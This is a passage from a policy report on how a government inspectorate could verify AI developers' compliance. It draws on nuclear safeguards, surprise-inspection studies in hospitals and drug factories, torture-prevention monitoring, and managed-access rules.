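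Even an unannounced inspector will be too slow for jobs, weights and logs, so the developer has to create a record beforehand that it cannot later change.

### Declarations before the inspectors arrive

Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem at plants that make reactor fuel. Material passes through these plants continuously, and inspectors cannot measure all of it. An operator that knows when they will come can make sure that everything matches the accounts on that day.

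Sanborn and Lu, in *A Review of Existing Model of No-Notice Randomized Inspection*, described the solution that researchers developed, called short-notice random inspection. In its full form, it works as follows:

1. The operator declares how much nuclear material each item contains. An item might be a cylinder of uranium hexafluoride, the raw material, or a finished fuel assembly. The declaration goes into a "mailbox", from which the operator cannot withdraw it.
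2. The operator keeps the item on site for an agreed "residence time".
3. The inspectorate draws up a list of possible inspection dates, close enough together that every item will be on site for at least one of them. It then chooses some of these dates at random and keeps the choice secret.
4. The inspectors arrive at short notice and measure items against the declarations.

An operator who has declared a false figure cannot correct it once the inspectors arrive. The operator also cannot limit false declarations to weeks without inspections, because nobody at the plant knows in advance which weeks those will be.

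The first American trial of the idea ran at a General Electric fuel plant in 1989 and 1990, with two hours' notice. The IAEA did not meet its goal of verifying all the material flowing in and out, and Sanborn and Lu thought the lack of a mailbox was one of the reasons. A 1993 trial at a Westinghouse plant added one. The plant faxed its declarations to the IAEA and also entered them in a tamper-evident computer on site. Inspectors came eight times at random over about six months. The trial largely worked, although a small percentage of items passed through the plant too quickly for inspectors to have any chance of checking them.

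A Swedish plant run by ABB Atom tried a variant in 1995 and 1996. It declared its material a week ahead, and inspectors could reach the production area within 30 minutes. The report on the trial praised the approach enthusiastically and said the operator favoured it. But the inspectors lacked the resources to take enough samples for an adequate chance of finding defects, and the plant could have swapped material between customers' batches. Inspectors still have to measure enough of the right items even when a mailbox stops the operator from changing its declaration.

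The same method would suit an AI developer's logs. Every hour, the developer could send the inspectorate a list of its running jobs, with the number of chips and the stated purpose of each. It could also send a digital fingerprint of the detailed logs, a short code that would change if anyone edited them. The inspectorate would not need to see the logs until it visited, but the developer would have to keep them for, say, 90 days, the equivalent of the residence time at a fuel plant. On a random day, inspectors would ask for the logs from a few randomly chosen hours and check them against the fingerprints. Deleting a log within that period would be a violation, whatever the log contained.

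This would not catch a job that the developer never logged. Ordinary nuclear accounting likewise did not cover Iraq's undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. The inspectorate would also need to check the declarations against something physical, such as electricity use or a sample of the chips.

### How many visits are enough

The chance of catching a violation depends on how long it lasts and how often inspectors come. Suppose that a violation lasts *d* days within a given year, and that inspectors who visit during it have a probability *q* of finding it. A visit on a random day falls during the violation with probability *d*/365, so it finds the violation with probability *qd*/365 and misses it with probability 1 − *qd*/365. If the inspectors make *k* visits on independently chosen days, the chance that at least one succeeds is

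P = 1 − (1 − *qd*/365)^*k*

Even with perfect inspectors (*q* = 1), short violations are hard to catch.

| Length of violation | 4 visits a year | 12 visits a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 3% | 9% |
| 7 days | 7% | 21% |
| 30 days | 29% | 64% |
| 90 days | 68% | 97% |

The inspectorate would need 27 visits a year for a 90% chance of catching a 30-day violation. If inspectors find only half of the violations in progress when they visit, 12 visits a year catch a 30-day violation 40% of the time instead of 64%. The share they find, *q*, has to be estimated from evidence such as experiments that compare announced and unannounced visits.

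Preserving records can help far more than adding visits. With 12 visits a year, inspectors have a 9% chance of discovering a secret three-day job if they have to catch it running. If its logs survive for another 90 days and inspectors can recognise the job in them, *d* rises from 3 to 93 and the chance rises to 97%. Even four visits a year would then give a 69% chance. Keeping records for a long time is also much cheaper than employing a large staff of inspectors.

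The negotiators who designed inspections for centrifuge plants in the early 1980s reasoned similarly. To detect a plant secretly making highly enriched uranium, they agreed on random, unannounced visits to the halls that hold the centrifuges. Sanborn and Lu reported an average of 4 to 12 visits a year, depending partly on how long the operator would need to modify the equipment and produce a significant quantity. A plant that an operator could convert quickly would therefore need more visits.

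The formula assumes that an inspection is equally likely on any day. If inspectors never work at weekends, a developer can run a job from Friday night to Sunday with no risk of interruption. Announced quarterly visits are worse, because a 30-day violation fits between two of them. The CPT sometimes visits police stations at night, which is inconvenient but removes one period that would otherwise be safe from inspection.

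A fixed number of visits also creates a safe period. If a statute requires exactly three visits to each developer a year and the third takes place in May, the developer knows it won't be inspected again until January. The inspectorate could avoid this by holding a random draw every morning, with odds that produce three visits a year on average, and adding a visit late in the year for any developer not yet drawn. A random draw should also count as a neutral criterion when the inspectorate applies for a warrant.

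Inspectors can also choose sites at random. Sanborn and Lu described a 1988 analysis by Markin, which found that inspecting a random selection of facilities could give a higher chance of detection than inspecting all of them with the same total effort. This holds when each visit requires some fixed effort, such as travelling or setting up instruments. An AI inspectorate with a small staff would probably do better to examine a few data centres thoroughly than to visit every one briefly.

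### How warnings get out

All these calculations fail if the site knows that inspectors are coming. On 5 April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Federal mining law banned advance notice of inspections, but investigators found that guards routinely announced inspectors' arrival over the radio, and surface staff then warned the crews underground. The crews could improve the ventilation or spread crushed limestone over explosive coal dust before the inspectors reached them.

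The inspectors had given no notice, but people at the mine still had as much time as the inspectors needed to get from the gate to the working areas. Effective notice is the time between the first warning anyone at the site receives and an inspector reaching the evidence. At an AI developer, a receptionist could alert the whole company with one message.

The maximum penalty for giving notice was small, at six months in prison and a $1,000 fine. The mine's head of security received three years, but for lying to investigators about the practice and trying to destroy records. A law for AI developers would need a heavier penalty for the tip-off itself, and it should apply to managers who set up a warning system as well as to the guard who uses it.

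A state can also learn of an inspection well before inspectors arrive. Under the standard safeguards agreement, the IAEA must submit each inspector's name, nationality and qualifications to the state for approval. Officials who know the names can look for them in visa applications, flight bookings and hotel registers. The Additional Protocol removes one of these clues by requiring states to issue multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year, as the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies notes. The European treaty goes further by barring states from using visa requirements to keep CPT members out.

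Governments sometimes pass the warning on to the site, as the U.S. Code requires for complementary access. Inspectors who arrive unannounced at an American nuclear site may have to wait outside, because a Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulation forbids the operator to admit an IAEA inspector until the commission has confirmed the inspector's credentials. The operator must also telephone the commission about any unannounced arrival. The check keeps impostors out, but it also gives staff time to prepare.

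The CPT accepts that guards need some time to check identities, but it treats a delay of an hour or more as a breach of the treaty, according to Kriebaum. That limit would be too generous at an AI developer, because a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can carry 4.5 terabytes in an hour.

A right to enter without notice does not guarantee quick entry either. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN weapons inspectors in Iraq had the right to move around the country without warning and to enter almost any site. *Is the Additional Protocol Sufficient to Verify Iran's Nuclear Program?* (Chin and Lincy, 2015) describes how Iraqi officials constantly obstructed and delayed them. Former inspectors told a roundtable that such powers were inherently confrontational and unsuited to long-term use.

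An AI inspectorate would have some advantages over these bodies. A national inspectorate would not need visas, and one with an office in the San Francisco Bay Area could reach the headquarters of most American frontier developers by car. Its inspectors could carry permanent badges that the developer had already checked, which would avoid identity checks at the door. The morning draw would also leave little time for a leak, although a judge and court staff would know about any visit that required a warrant. Data centres are harder to reach because many are far from where any inspector lives. The inspectorate could station people near the largest ones or send teams on regular trips that only sometimes ended in an inspection.

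It could also test whether its plans were leaking. On some mornings, it could draw a date and a site as usual and tell the few people who normally know, but send no inspectors. If jobs at that site stopped or deletions rose more often on those days than on others, someone who knew about the draw was probably leaking it.

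## What studies show about surprise visits

Unannounced inspections cost more and are harder to organise than announced ones, so they need to achieve something that announced ones would not. Researchers have looked for three effects. Inspectors who arrive without warning may find more problems. The possibility of a visit may make people behave better on days when nobody comes. And inspections may improve conditions whether or not they are announced, in which case an inspectorate might do better to spend its money on more visits than on secrecy. Evidence for one of these effects is not evidence for the others. The studies cover hospitals, drug factories, city air, workplaces and prisons, so applying them to AI developers takes some judgement.

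### A randomised trial in Danish hospitals

Denmark's accreditation institute used to survey hospitals every three years on dates it announced in advance. Doctors complained that preparing for the surveyors took time away from patients, so in 2014 the institute considered switching to unannounced visits. Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues tested the idea in a randomised trial, reported in *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (2017).

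The researchers invited all 30 of the country's public hospitals, and 23 took part. Each hospital received a date for a meeting between its managers and the surveyors, and so assumed that the inspection would take place on the two days before. The surveyors came on those days at 11 randomly chosen hospitals and about three months early at the other 12. Nine trained surveyors, working in randomly assigned pairs of a doctor and a nurse, rated the departments they visited on 113 indicators of organisation, patient care and safety.

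| | Announced | Unannounced |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 11 | 12 |
| Measurements (16,202 in total) | 7,683 | 8,519 |
| Standard consistently met | 96.5% | 96.0% |
| Standard not consistently met | 3.5% | 4.0% |

In the main statistical analysis, compliance was 0.6 percentage points lower in the unannounced group, so surprise visits found slightly more problems. But the difference was well within the range of chance (P = 0.54; 95% confidence interval from 2.5 points lower to 1.3 points higher). On six standards critical to patient safety, compliance was 0.78 points lower, which was also not statistically significant. Ehlers and colleagues concluded that unannounced surveys were no better than announced ones at detecting problems in Danish hospitals.

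The trial could have missed a moderate effect. At the lower end of the confidence interval, surprise would have raised the share of problems found from 3.5% to about 6%. The researchers designed the trial to detect a rise from 5% to 10%. Results from the same hospital also resembled each other much more than they had expected, so the 16,202 measurements provided less independent information than planned.

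A bigger weakness was that managers who knew the date had little reason to prepare, because the organisers had agreed not to publish the hospitals' results or let them affect accreditation. Ehlers and colleagues acknowledged that some managers may have deliberately done nothing, although they could not confirm rumours of this. If the hospitals given notice didn't prepare, the trial compared two groups of unprepared hospitals and could not have found much difference.

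Other hospital evidence is mixed. Ehlers and colleagues cited a pilot in two Australian accreditation programmes, which indicated that more organisations would fail a short-notice survey than had failed their previous one, though organisations can also get worse between surveys for reasons unrelated to notice. Studies of American hospitals did not show a clear effect from the main accreditor's move to unannounced visits in 2006.

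Surprise visits did prove practical in the Danish trial. The surveyors had no trouble finding the staff and data they needed, and hospital employees responded positively.

### Drug factories in India and China

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects factories that make drugs for the American market. It usually inspects American plants unannounced, but it has generally given foreign ones weeks or months of notice. Sweeney (2025), in *The FDA Drug Inspectorate Updates*, attributed this partly to the need for visas and translators, safety concerns, and the high cost of foreign inspections. Foreign factories have far more to lose than the Danish hospitals did, because the FDA can block their products from entering the United States.

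In January 2014, the FDA began a pilot programme in India that gave factories little or no notice of inspections. The journalist Katherine Eban (2019) described the first one, at a plant owned by the drug company Ranbaxy. An FDA official feared that word of the planned Monday visit had leaked, so he booked flights outside the agency's travel system and sent two investigators on Sunday instead. They found dozens of workers backdating training, laboratory and cleaning records, and a notebook listing the documents to forge before the inspectors came.

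The plant had learned about the planned Monday visit before any investigators arrived. If they had kept to the plan, they would probably have seen complete records and taken them as evidence that the plant was well run. Another factory had perfectly ordered records of sterility tests on samples that did not exist.

According to Eban, the share of inspections that led to the FDA's most serious classification, "official action indicated", rose by almost 60% during the pilot. This is the largest effect measured in these studies, but surprise may not account for all of it. The pilot had no control group. It also stopped companies from arranging the inspectors' travel, which had included shopping trips and golf outings, so the inspectors became more independent as the visits became less predictable. The pilot began months after Ranbaxy had pleaded guilty to seven felonies, when the FDA had good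 reason to look harder at Indian factories in general.

The FDA ended the programme in July 2015 and later said only that it had decided to do so after an evaluation. It started a better-designed pilot in India and China in March 2022. In November 2024, GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, reported that the FDA planned about 250 unannounced and 250 announced inspections. The FDA will compare the violations found, the costs and the practical problems in the two groups. By May 2024, it had begun 142 inspections, 110 of them unannounced.

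This pilot may underestimate what surprise can achieve. It counts a visit as unannounced if the factory had 72 hours' notice or less, compared with at least eight weeks for announced visits, so many of its "unannounced" visits could be what this report calls short-notice inspections. One investigator told Eban, "You give them a weekend, they'll put up a building," and three days is long enough to forge a lot of paperwork.

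The sample is also fairly small. In fiscal year 2019, 13% of the FDA's drug inspections led to the most serious classification. If surprise raised that rate by 60%, as in the first Indian pilot, it would be about 21%. A study with 250 visits of each kind would detect that difference, by the usual standard of statistical significance, only about two times in three.

The pilot was about 61% complete in October 2025, according to Sweeney, and the evaluation was still in progress. In May 2025, before the evaluation was finished, the FDA announced that it would expand unannounced inspections of foreign factories making food, medicines and other medical products. RAPS's *FDA unannounced foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026* confirmed that the number had grown in those two countries, but a count of visits does not show whether surprise helped.

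The FDA said it found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as in the United States, even though foreign companies had advance notice of inspections. This shows that announced inspections can find many problems, but it doesn't measure the effect of surprise, because foreign factories may have more problems to find.

An Indian industry group told the Pharmaceutical Ingredients Review (2026) that the share of inspections of Indian plants with the most serious outcome fell from 12% in 2015 to 8% in 2025, while low-notice visits became more common. Better behaviour could explain the fall, but so could the closure of bad plants or a change in which plants the FDA inspected. Smith (2025), in *FDA India Office Updates*, reported that at the end of fiscal year 2024, 13% of Indian facilities had the most serious outcome at their latest inspection, the highest share of any region. This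 share is not directly comparable with the industry group's figures, because it counts facilities by their latest result and the group counted each year's inspections.

Inspectors found problems at about 1.1 times the rate without notice as with notice in the Danish hospitals, and at almost 1.6 times the rate in the first Indian pilot. Neither study measures *q*, the probability in the earlier timing formula that inspectors find a violation in progress, because nobody knows how many problems the inspectors missed. An AI inspectorate could measure *q* more directly by asking a few managers at a developer to plant harmless violations, such as an undeclared job on a small number of chips, and counting how many its inspectors found.

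### Behaviour between visits

People who know when they will be measured can choose to behave well only then. In *Unwatched Pollution* (2021), the economist Eric Zou studied American air-quality monitors that took a reading only once every six days, on a schedule the federal government published in advance. He used satellite data to estimate pollution in the same areas every day and found that the air was about 1.6% dirtier on days without a reading.

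The gap was small on average but larger when a city was at risk of breaking the federal limit. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on the days with readings, which suggests that local governments were helping to time the reductions. The monitors worked properly, but the sample was biased because polluters and officials knew the schedule. They could not have planned around a random schedule, although Zou's study did not test one.

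Hospital staff also behave differently while inspectors are in the building. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) covers 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012. It compares about 245,000 admissions during inspection weeks with about 1.46 million in the three weeks before and after. All the patients were on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65.

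Of the patients admitted during inspections, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of the others. After adjustment, the difference was 0.12 percentage points (confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22), or roughly 290 fewer deaths among the patients admitted in inspection weeks. At major teaching hospitals, the death rate fell from 6.41% to 5.93% during inspections.

Since these visits were unannounced, the hospitals could not have chosen healthier patients in advance, and the patients in the two groups were similar. Mortality most likely fell because staff took more care while someone was watching, and it then returned to its usual level. The prospect of another surprise visit evidently did not sustain that extra care, perhaps because the next full survey was usually years away.

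These two studies suggest that occasional visits may not deter misconduct all year. Altaf Lal, who led the FDA's first Indian pilot, told Eban, "You can't have the month of January as your good manufacturing month." Random timing stops a company from complying only in the month it expects inspectors, but a company that expects one visit every few years may still decide to risk getting caught.

Managers at an AI developer could tell staff to stop using an unapproved model whenever inspectors were in the building, then let them resume the following week. Even inspectors who arrived without warning would see good behaviour, so they would have to examine records from the weeks before their arrival to learn what normally happened.

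### Whether inspection itself helps

The strongest evidence that inspections can have a lasting effect comes from California, where the state's workplace safety agency randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces inspected between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked.

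Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales or made firms more likely to close. Random selection matters because agencies often send inspectors to workplaces after an accident. Injuries at those workplaces would probably fall even without an inspection, because the previous year had been unusually bad.

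Workplace safety inspectors in the United States normally arrive without notice, but this study had no group that received announced inspections. It measured the combined effect of an inspection, including the visit, any fines and any orders to fix hazards, so it cannot show how much of the benefit came from surprise.

The improvement in California lasted longer than the one in American hospitals, which may be because the problems were different. A guard fitted to a cutting machine stays there after the inspector leaves, but a nurse may become less careful again. An inspection of an AI developer would therefore probably have a more lasting effect if it led to changes in systems, such as preventing most staff from copying model weights or deleting logs. The effect of a reminder to take safety reviews seriously might wear off within weeks.

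The FDA's records also suggest that inspection helps. RAPS reported that a study led by Duke University economist Emily Cuddy examined the agency's drug inspections from 2012 to 2022 and found that factories tended to comply less well the longer it had been since their last inspection. This is only an association, and how the FDA chooses factories to inspect could distort it in either direction. The FDA tries to visit risky factories more often, which should leave safer ones with the longest gaps. But it also makes some visits in response to warnings, and inspectors are more likely to find problems on those visits.

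The choice of which sites to inspect can strongly affect such figures, as it did during the pandemic. According to GAO, the share of FDA drug inspections with the most serious outcome rose from 13% in fiscal year 2019 to 30% in 2021. The number of serious outcomes did not rise. The agency had cancelled most routine visits and was mainly inspecting factories it already had reason to worry about. An AI inspectorate that published only the share of visits that found violations could mislead people in the same way.

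### Torture prevention in 16 countries

No one has run a randomised trial of prison visits like the one in Danish hospitals. The main quantitative evidence comes from Richard Carver and Lisa Handley's book *Does Torture Prevention Work?* (2016). The Association for the Prevention of Torture, which campaigns for visits to places of detention, had asked them whether the usual preventive measures reduced the risk of torture. More than 20 researchers spent four years studying the period from 1985 to 2014 in 16 countries, including Norway and Ethiopia.

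Carver and Handley's researchers first needed a measure of torture. Counting reported cases would have been misleading, because open countries report a larger share of the abuse that occurs. On one existing scale, torture appeared much more common in the United Kingdom than in Ethiopia. The researchers instead scored each country for each year, using human rights reports, statistics and interviews, and other experts reviewed the scores.

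The score ran from 0 to 5. A country received 0 to 3 points for how often torture occurred, another point if it took place throughout the country, and another if the methods were especially severe. The researchers also sorted dozens of preventive measures into four groups and rated each measure from 0 to 2 according to how well it met international standards. They rated the law separately from what officials did.

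| Group | Examples | Relationship with less torture, in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Detention safeguards | Telling the family, access to a lawyer, medical examinations, no secret detention | By far the strongest |
| Prosecution of torturers | Investigations, convictions, no amnesties | Second strongest |
| Monitoring | Visits, interviews, published reports | Weaker, but discernible |
| Complaints bodies | Referring cases to prosecutors | No detectable effect, in Carver and Handley's judgement |

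The ranking comes partly from simple correlations. When the researchers accounted for democracy, armed conflict, national income and population, detention safeguards were the only group of measures with a nearly consistent, statistically significant link to less torture. Carver and Handley later summarised the findings in *Evaluating national preventive mechanisms*, writing that adopting any of the measures in law had no effect unless officials also carried them out.

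An AI statute could have the same weakness. A right of entry could exist in law for years while the inspectorate had no staff or its inspectors never got further than a conversation in the lobby. Detention safeguards work every day, even when no monitor is present. Their nearest equivalents at an AI developer would be permanent rules, such as automatic logging, limits on who can copy model weights, and a requirement that a second person approve risky experiments.

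The study also rated individual monitoring measures. Petersen (2018), in *Factor interaction in prevention of torture*, a detailed review of the book, listed those most strongly related to lower torture scores. The legal measures were the powers to make unannounced visits and conduct interviews, and a duty to produce reports. In practice, the strongest was monitors' freedom from punishment for their work, followed by conducting interviews, training monitors and publishing reports.

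Interviews therefore appear on both lists, while unannounced visits appear only as a legal power. The book found practice to be a much better predictor than law, so its evidence for interviewing detainees is stronger than its evidence for unannounced visits. The book does not show how much privacy adds to an interview's effect. Petersen asked whether monitors interviewed prisoners in private or in front of guards, and gave Ethiopia as an example of the problem. Petersen also noted that the study had not systematically analysed reprisals against prisoners who talked.

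All these findings are correlations. A government that wants to end torture may admit monitors, prosecute abusive officers and let suspects call lawyers at about the same time, in which case no single measure would explain all of the improvement. The study also covered few mature national preventive mechanisms (NPMs). The UN protocol that requires them came into force only in 2006, so it applied in at most nine of the 30 years studied, and several of the countries, including India, Israel and Ethiopia, had not joined it.

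Petersen, a former vice-chair of the UN body that visits prisons, objected more specifically that Carver and Handley compared the groups of measures without analysing how one affected another. If monitors persuaded the police to notify families after every arrest, and notification then deterred torture, comparing the two measures could make notification look important and monitoring look weak, even though the monitors had caused the improvement. In the data, monitoring improved much more than the other measures over the 30 years, while torture declined.

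Carver and Handley's later model for evaluating NPMs partly answers this objection by treating better detention and prosecution practices as possible results of the monitors' recommendations. But their original study did not measure the size of that indirect effect, so its low ranking of monitoring is not good evidence that visits achieve little.

Georgia is the most promising case. Monitors visited police stations in some areas every week, and torture by the police there fell dramatically. Petersen argued that this success had been hidden by averaging Georgia with countries where monitors came rarely or did poor work. When Carver and Handley returned in 2019, they found that Georgia's NPM had significantly reduced torture and other ill-treatment over its ten years. But the country had also passed an anti-torture law, trained officials and elected a new government after a prison scandal.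 The visits probably helped, but we can't tell from Georgia what weekly visits would achieve without those changes.

Petersen also criticised the torture score. A few cases of severe torture spread across a country would earn three points, the same as routine but less severe torture in one region. And if police switched to methods that leave no marks, the score could fall even though they were only hiding the abuse better. An AI inspectorate that scored companies would face the same risk, since a developer could improve its score by recording fewer incidents.

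More recent research has focused on the monitors themselves. In *(Semi)independent Human Rights Advocates*, Heintze (2025) collected 718 annual reports by NPMs in 74 countries and used AI models to translate them and extract details about each body's visits, budget and obstacles. On a sample that people had also coded by hand, the extraction was roughly 80% accurate or better for every indicator except the frequency of visits, the indicator that matters most here.

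Heintze's draft sets out hypotheses and methods but has no results yet. It mainly argues that governments with good human rights records have less to fear from a strong monitor, while those with more abuse to hide may keep theirs weak. If she is right, countries with strong monitors will often have low levels of torture even where the monitors did not reduce it. Voluntary inspections of AI developers would have the same problem, because the companies with the least to hide would be the most willing to agree to them.

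### When surprise would matter at an AI developer

Surprise is most useful when a bad result would hurt the company. Indian drug factories could lose their largest foreign market, whereas the Danish hospitals risked nothing in the trial. Like those factories, an AI developer would have an incentive to prepare if inspectors could recommend suspending a model, or if their report could frighten customers and investors.

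Incentives make early voluntary trials hard to interpret. If several developers let inspectors make announced and unannounced visits on the condition that nobody publishes or acts on the results, the two kinds of visit might well find the same number of problems, as they did in Denmark. That would not show that surprise is unnecessary when real penalties apply.

Surprise also helps only if the company could fix or hide the problem within the notice period. A developer could easily do this with paperwork. If a safety framework requires a manager to approve each internal deployment after reading the test results, staff could write and backdate months of approvals over a weekend, as workers at the Ranbaxy plant tried to do. An inspector who arrived unannounced might find the approvals missing. But if the developer had sent the inspectorate a digital fingerprint of each approval when a manager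 signed it, backdating would fail even with a month's notice, and surprise would add little.

Inspectors also need to recognise a violation when they see it. Investigators in India could see flies in a sample room and half-completed forms on a desk, but a forbidden training run looks much like a permitted one from the outside, because both are chips running in a data centre. Surprise will not help an inspector who cannot interpret the job logs. It may help more with interviews, since inspectors could ask employees about work they were doing that morning.

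Finally, companies must not learn of a visit in advance. Before the Indian pilot, hotel staff passed on inspectors' itineraries, and executives at different companies shared them in a WhatsApp group. American AI developers are few and close together, and their employees often know each other. If inspectors visited several developers in one week, news of the first visit could reach the others before the inspectors did. An inspectorate that suspected an industry-wide problem should therefore enter all the relevant offices at the same time, even if this used up much of its annual budget for visits.

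The inspectorate could also vary the notice it gives at random, as the FDA's current pilot does, and learn from the results. But monthly visits to ten developers would produce only 120 inspections a year, so it would need more than four years to match the 500 visits planned for that pilot, and it would learn less from repeated visits to the same ten companies than from visits to hundreds of separate factories. In the meantime, it would have to decide case by case how much notice to give. It could announce a visit to check whether a developer had installed new access controls, since a company that rushed to install them beforehand would have done what the inspectors wanted. It should give no notice when it wants to know whether staff follow the rules on an ordinary day.

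## Entering a site that holds secrets

Even when an inspector can arrive without warning, the people at the site may have good reasons not to give immediate access to the evidence. An AI developer's offices hold training methods that competitors would like to see, and its computers hold model weights that a thief could copy. Nuclear and chemical inspectors have dealt with similar concerns for decades.

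### The secret centrifuges

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas to raise its share of uranium-235, the isotope that reactors and bombs need. An enrichment plant connects thousands of centrifuges with pipes into groups called cascades. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 5% or less, and bombs use about 90%. The same centrifuges can produce both, so the IAEA wanted to look inside the cascade halls. The plants' owners wanted to keep outsiders away, because a visitor who learned how the centrifuges worked could help a competitor, or a government that wanted a bomb, build them.

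In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a former IAEA official described how the Dutch enrichment plant at Almelo turned inspectors away from its halls. They could still work outside, but he said this gave no assurance that the plant was not diverting uranium or enriching it too far.

In November 1980, the IAEA, its European counterpart Euratom and six countries with centrifuge technology (Britain, the Netherlands, West Germany, the United States, Japan and Australia) set up the Hexapartite Safeguards Project to find a compromise. Menzel writes in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* that, after two and a half years of study, they were convinced that "limited frequency unannounced access" to the halls was the best solution for commercial plants.

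Under this arrangement, inspectors could arrive at a plant without notice and ask to enter a cascade hall, and the operator had two hours to let them in. Switzerland's *Safeguards Ordinance of 4 June 2021* (2021) sets the same limit for unannounced nuclear inspections. The "limited frequency" was an average of 4 to 12 visits a year, according to Sanborn and Lu, so operators knew roughly how often they would have to open the halls.

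Inside, inspectors could look around, measure radiation, take samples, and apply and check seals, according to an IAEA glossary. They looked for changes, such as new pipes or valves, that would let the operator enrich uranium further than it had declared. They did not see inside the centrifuges, whose casings hid the most valuable secrets. They followed agreed routes, and the two hours gave the operator time to cover other sensitive equipment.

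The project even limited what inspectors could learn from their instruments. According to *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades*, the project recommended a "go/no-go" radiation test that showed only whether the gas in the pipes was enriched to less than 20%. A plant that had declared 5% enrichment could have passed this test while enriching to 19%, so inspectors also needed measurements from outside the halls.

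Two hours was short enough because an operator could not rebuild a cascade and then restore it in that time. The arrangement worked less well as plants grew. *Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Inspection Frequency and Remote Monitoring Issues* (Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues, 2010) concluded that unannounced inspections could detect the production of highly enriched uranium only if the operator needed about 20 to 30 days to make enough for a bomb, which was likely only at small plants. For large plants, it recommended instruments that measured all the uranium passing through, with four to seven unannounced visits a year to take samples and check the instruments for tampering.

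The project also left a gap, because an operator could feed undeclared uranium into the plant, enrich it to the permitted 5% and send it to a small hidden plant to be enriched to 90%. According to figures in *Defining the Needs for Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Advanced Safeguards* (Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues, 2010), enriching natural uranium to 5% takes 78% of the work needed to reach 90%. The IAEA later added random inspections and mailbox declarations to address this gap.

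Despite these weaknesses, the IAEA was still using the same basic approach in 2010, although Boyer and colleagues noted that China, Brazil and Iran had different ones. *Uranium Enrichment Safeguards*, a 2017 document from Los Alamos National Laboratory, still listed access to the halls among the standard checks. The arrangement's long use shows that operators could tolerate unannounced visits, but not how many violations the visits would have caught.

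The compromise was possible because the secret was inside the casings, while illegal enrichment would show up in the pipes and the gas. An AI inspectorate would have to find similar ways to separate evidence of violations from secrets. A job log can show how many chips a training run used and when, without revealing the training method. But an inspector who doubts the stated purpose of the run may need to read its code, which may reveal the method.

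### Managed access

Managed access means entry under agreed limits that protect secrets while letting inspectors check a specific claim. Under the Additional Protocol, a state can ask for such limits to protect commercial secrets, safety or information that would help someone build a bomb. Hirsch explained that staff might cover equipment or switch off screens. But the limits must not stop the IAEA from getting "credible assurance" that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

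A state can tell the IAEA in advance which places may need managed access, so the two sides can settle many disagreements before inspectors arrive. Secrecy alone does not put a place off limits. Kerr and Nikitin (2017) pointed out in *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* that the IAEA's agreements allow access even to military sites.

The American version is much weaker. In a 2002 letter described by Hirsch, the United States told the IAEA that it alone would decide when to use its national security exclusion, and that it intended to make "full and repeated use" of it. An AI law with a similar exclusion could exempt much of a company that worked for the armed forces. It would be better to send inspectors with security clearances and limit any exclusion to named rooms and systems.

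Someone also has to settle disputes over access during the inspection. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the leader of the US government team that accompanies IAEA inspectors decides whether a request to see an area or item is consistent with the Protocol. A government official could do the same at an AI developer, so that the company's lawyers would not decide what inspectors may see.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, has a procedure called a challenge inspection. Any member state can request an inspection of any site in another member state, declared or not, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The convention's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority vote within 12 hours of receiving the request.

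| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The accused state learns which site inspectors want to visit | At least 12 hours before they reach the country's point of entry |
| The state starts recording vehicles that leave the site | 12 hours after inspectors reach the point of entry |
| Inspectors reach the edge of the site | 36 hours after they reach the point of entry |
| Inspectors get inside | 108 hours after they reach the point of entry |
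| The inspection ends | After 84 hours, unless the state agrees to more |

The state must make every reasonable effort to show that it is complying with the convention. It may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to checking whether a listed chemical is present. It can also ask inspectors to enter only a set number of buildings of their choice. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concern in another way.

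No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so the evidence that the procedure works comes from exercises. A government that asks for one has to accuse another publicly and risks embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing. Choosing AI developers at random for inspection avoids this problem, because a visit would not imply that anyone suspected the developer.

The convention's timetable would not work for digital evidence, because a state can have five days between learning which site will be inspected and letting inspectors in. While they wait, inspectors can watch the gates for trucks carrying chemical drums, but they would not see model weights being sent out over a network.

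### Asking inspectors to wait

The CPT's treaty takes a stricter approach to delay. A government may object to the time or place of a visit only on these grounds:

- national defence
- public safety
- serious disorder in a place of detention
- a person's medical condition
- an urgent interrogation about a serious crime

In the consultations that follow an objection, the government and the committee may agree to move a detainee to another place where the committee can see them. While the objection delays the visit, the government must still give the committee information about that person.

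An AI law could have an even shorter list. A fire or another immediate danger to people would justify keeping inspectors out of a building. A cyberattack in progress might justify keeping them off the affected systems, since new users logging in could interfere with the response. The list would leave out confidentiality, because managed access deals with it, and a training run in progress, because a large developer almost always has one. The company would still have to preserve its data during any delay.

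### An entry procedure for AI developers

An AI inspectorate could combine the nuclear project's advance agreements with much faster entry. Most of the preparation would happen before anyone knew the date of a visit.

1. The government vets a pool of perhaps 30 inspectors, and each developer checks their identities and issues badges. A developer can object to an inspector for a specific reason, such as a recent job at a competitor. Under the Additional Protocol, a state can reject an inspector within three months without giving any reason. A company with that power could reject everyone who understood machine learning.
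2. The developer keeps laptops ready for inspectors at each site. It manages these devices itself, and inspectors leave their own phones and computers in a locker. The accounts on the laptops can read agreed systems but cannot change or export anything. They stay disabled until an inspector and a company security officer both activate them.
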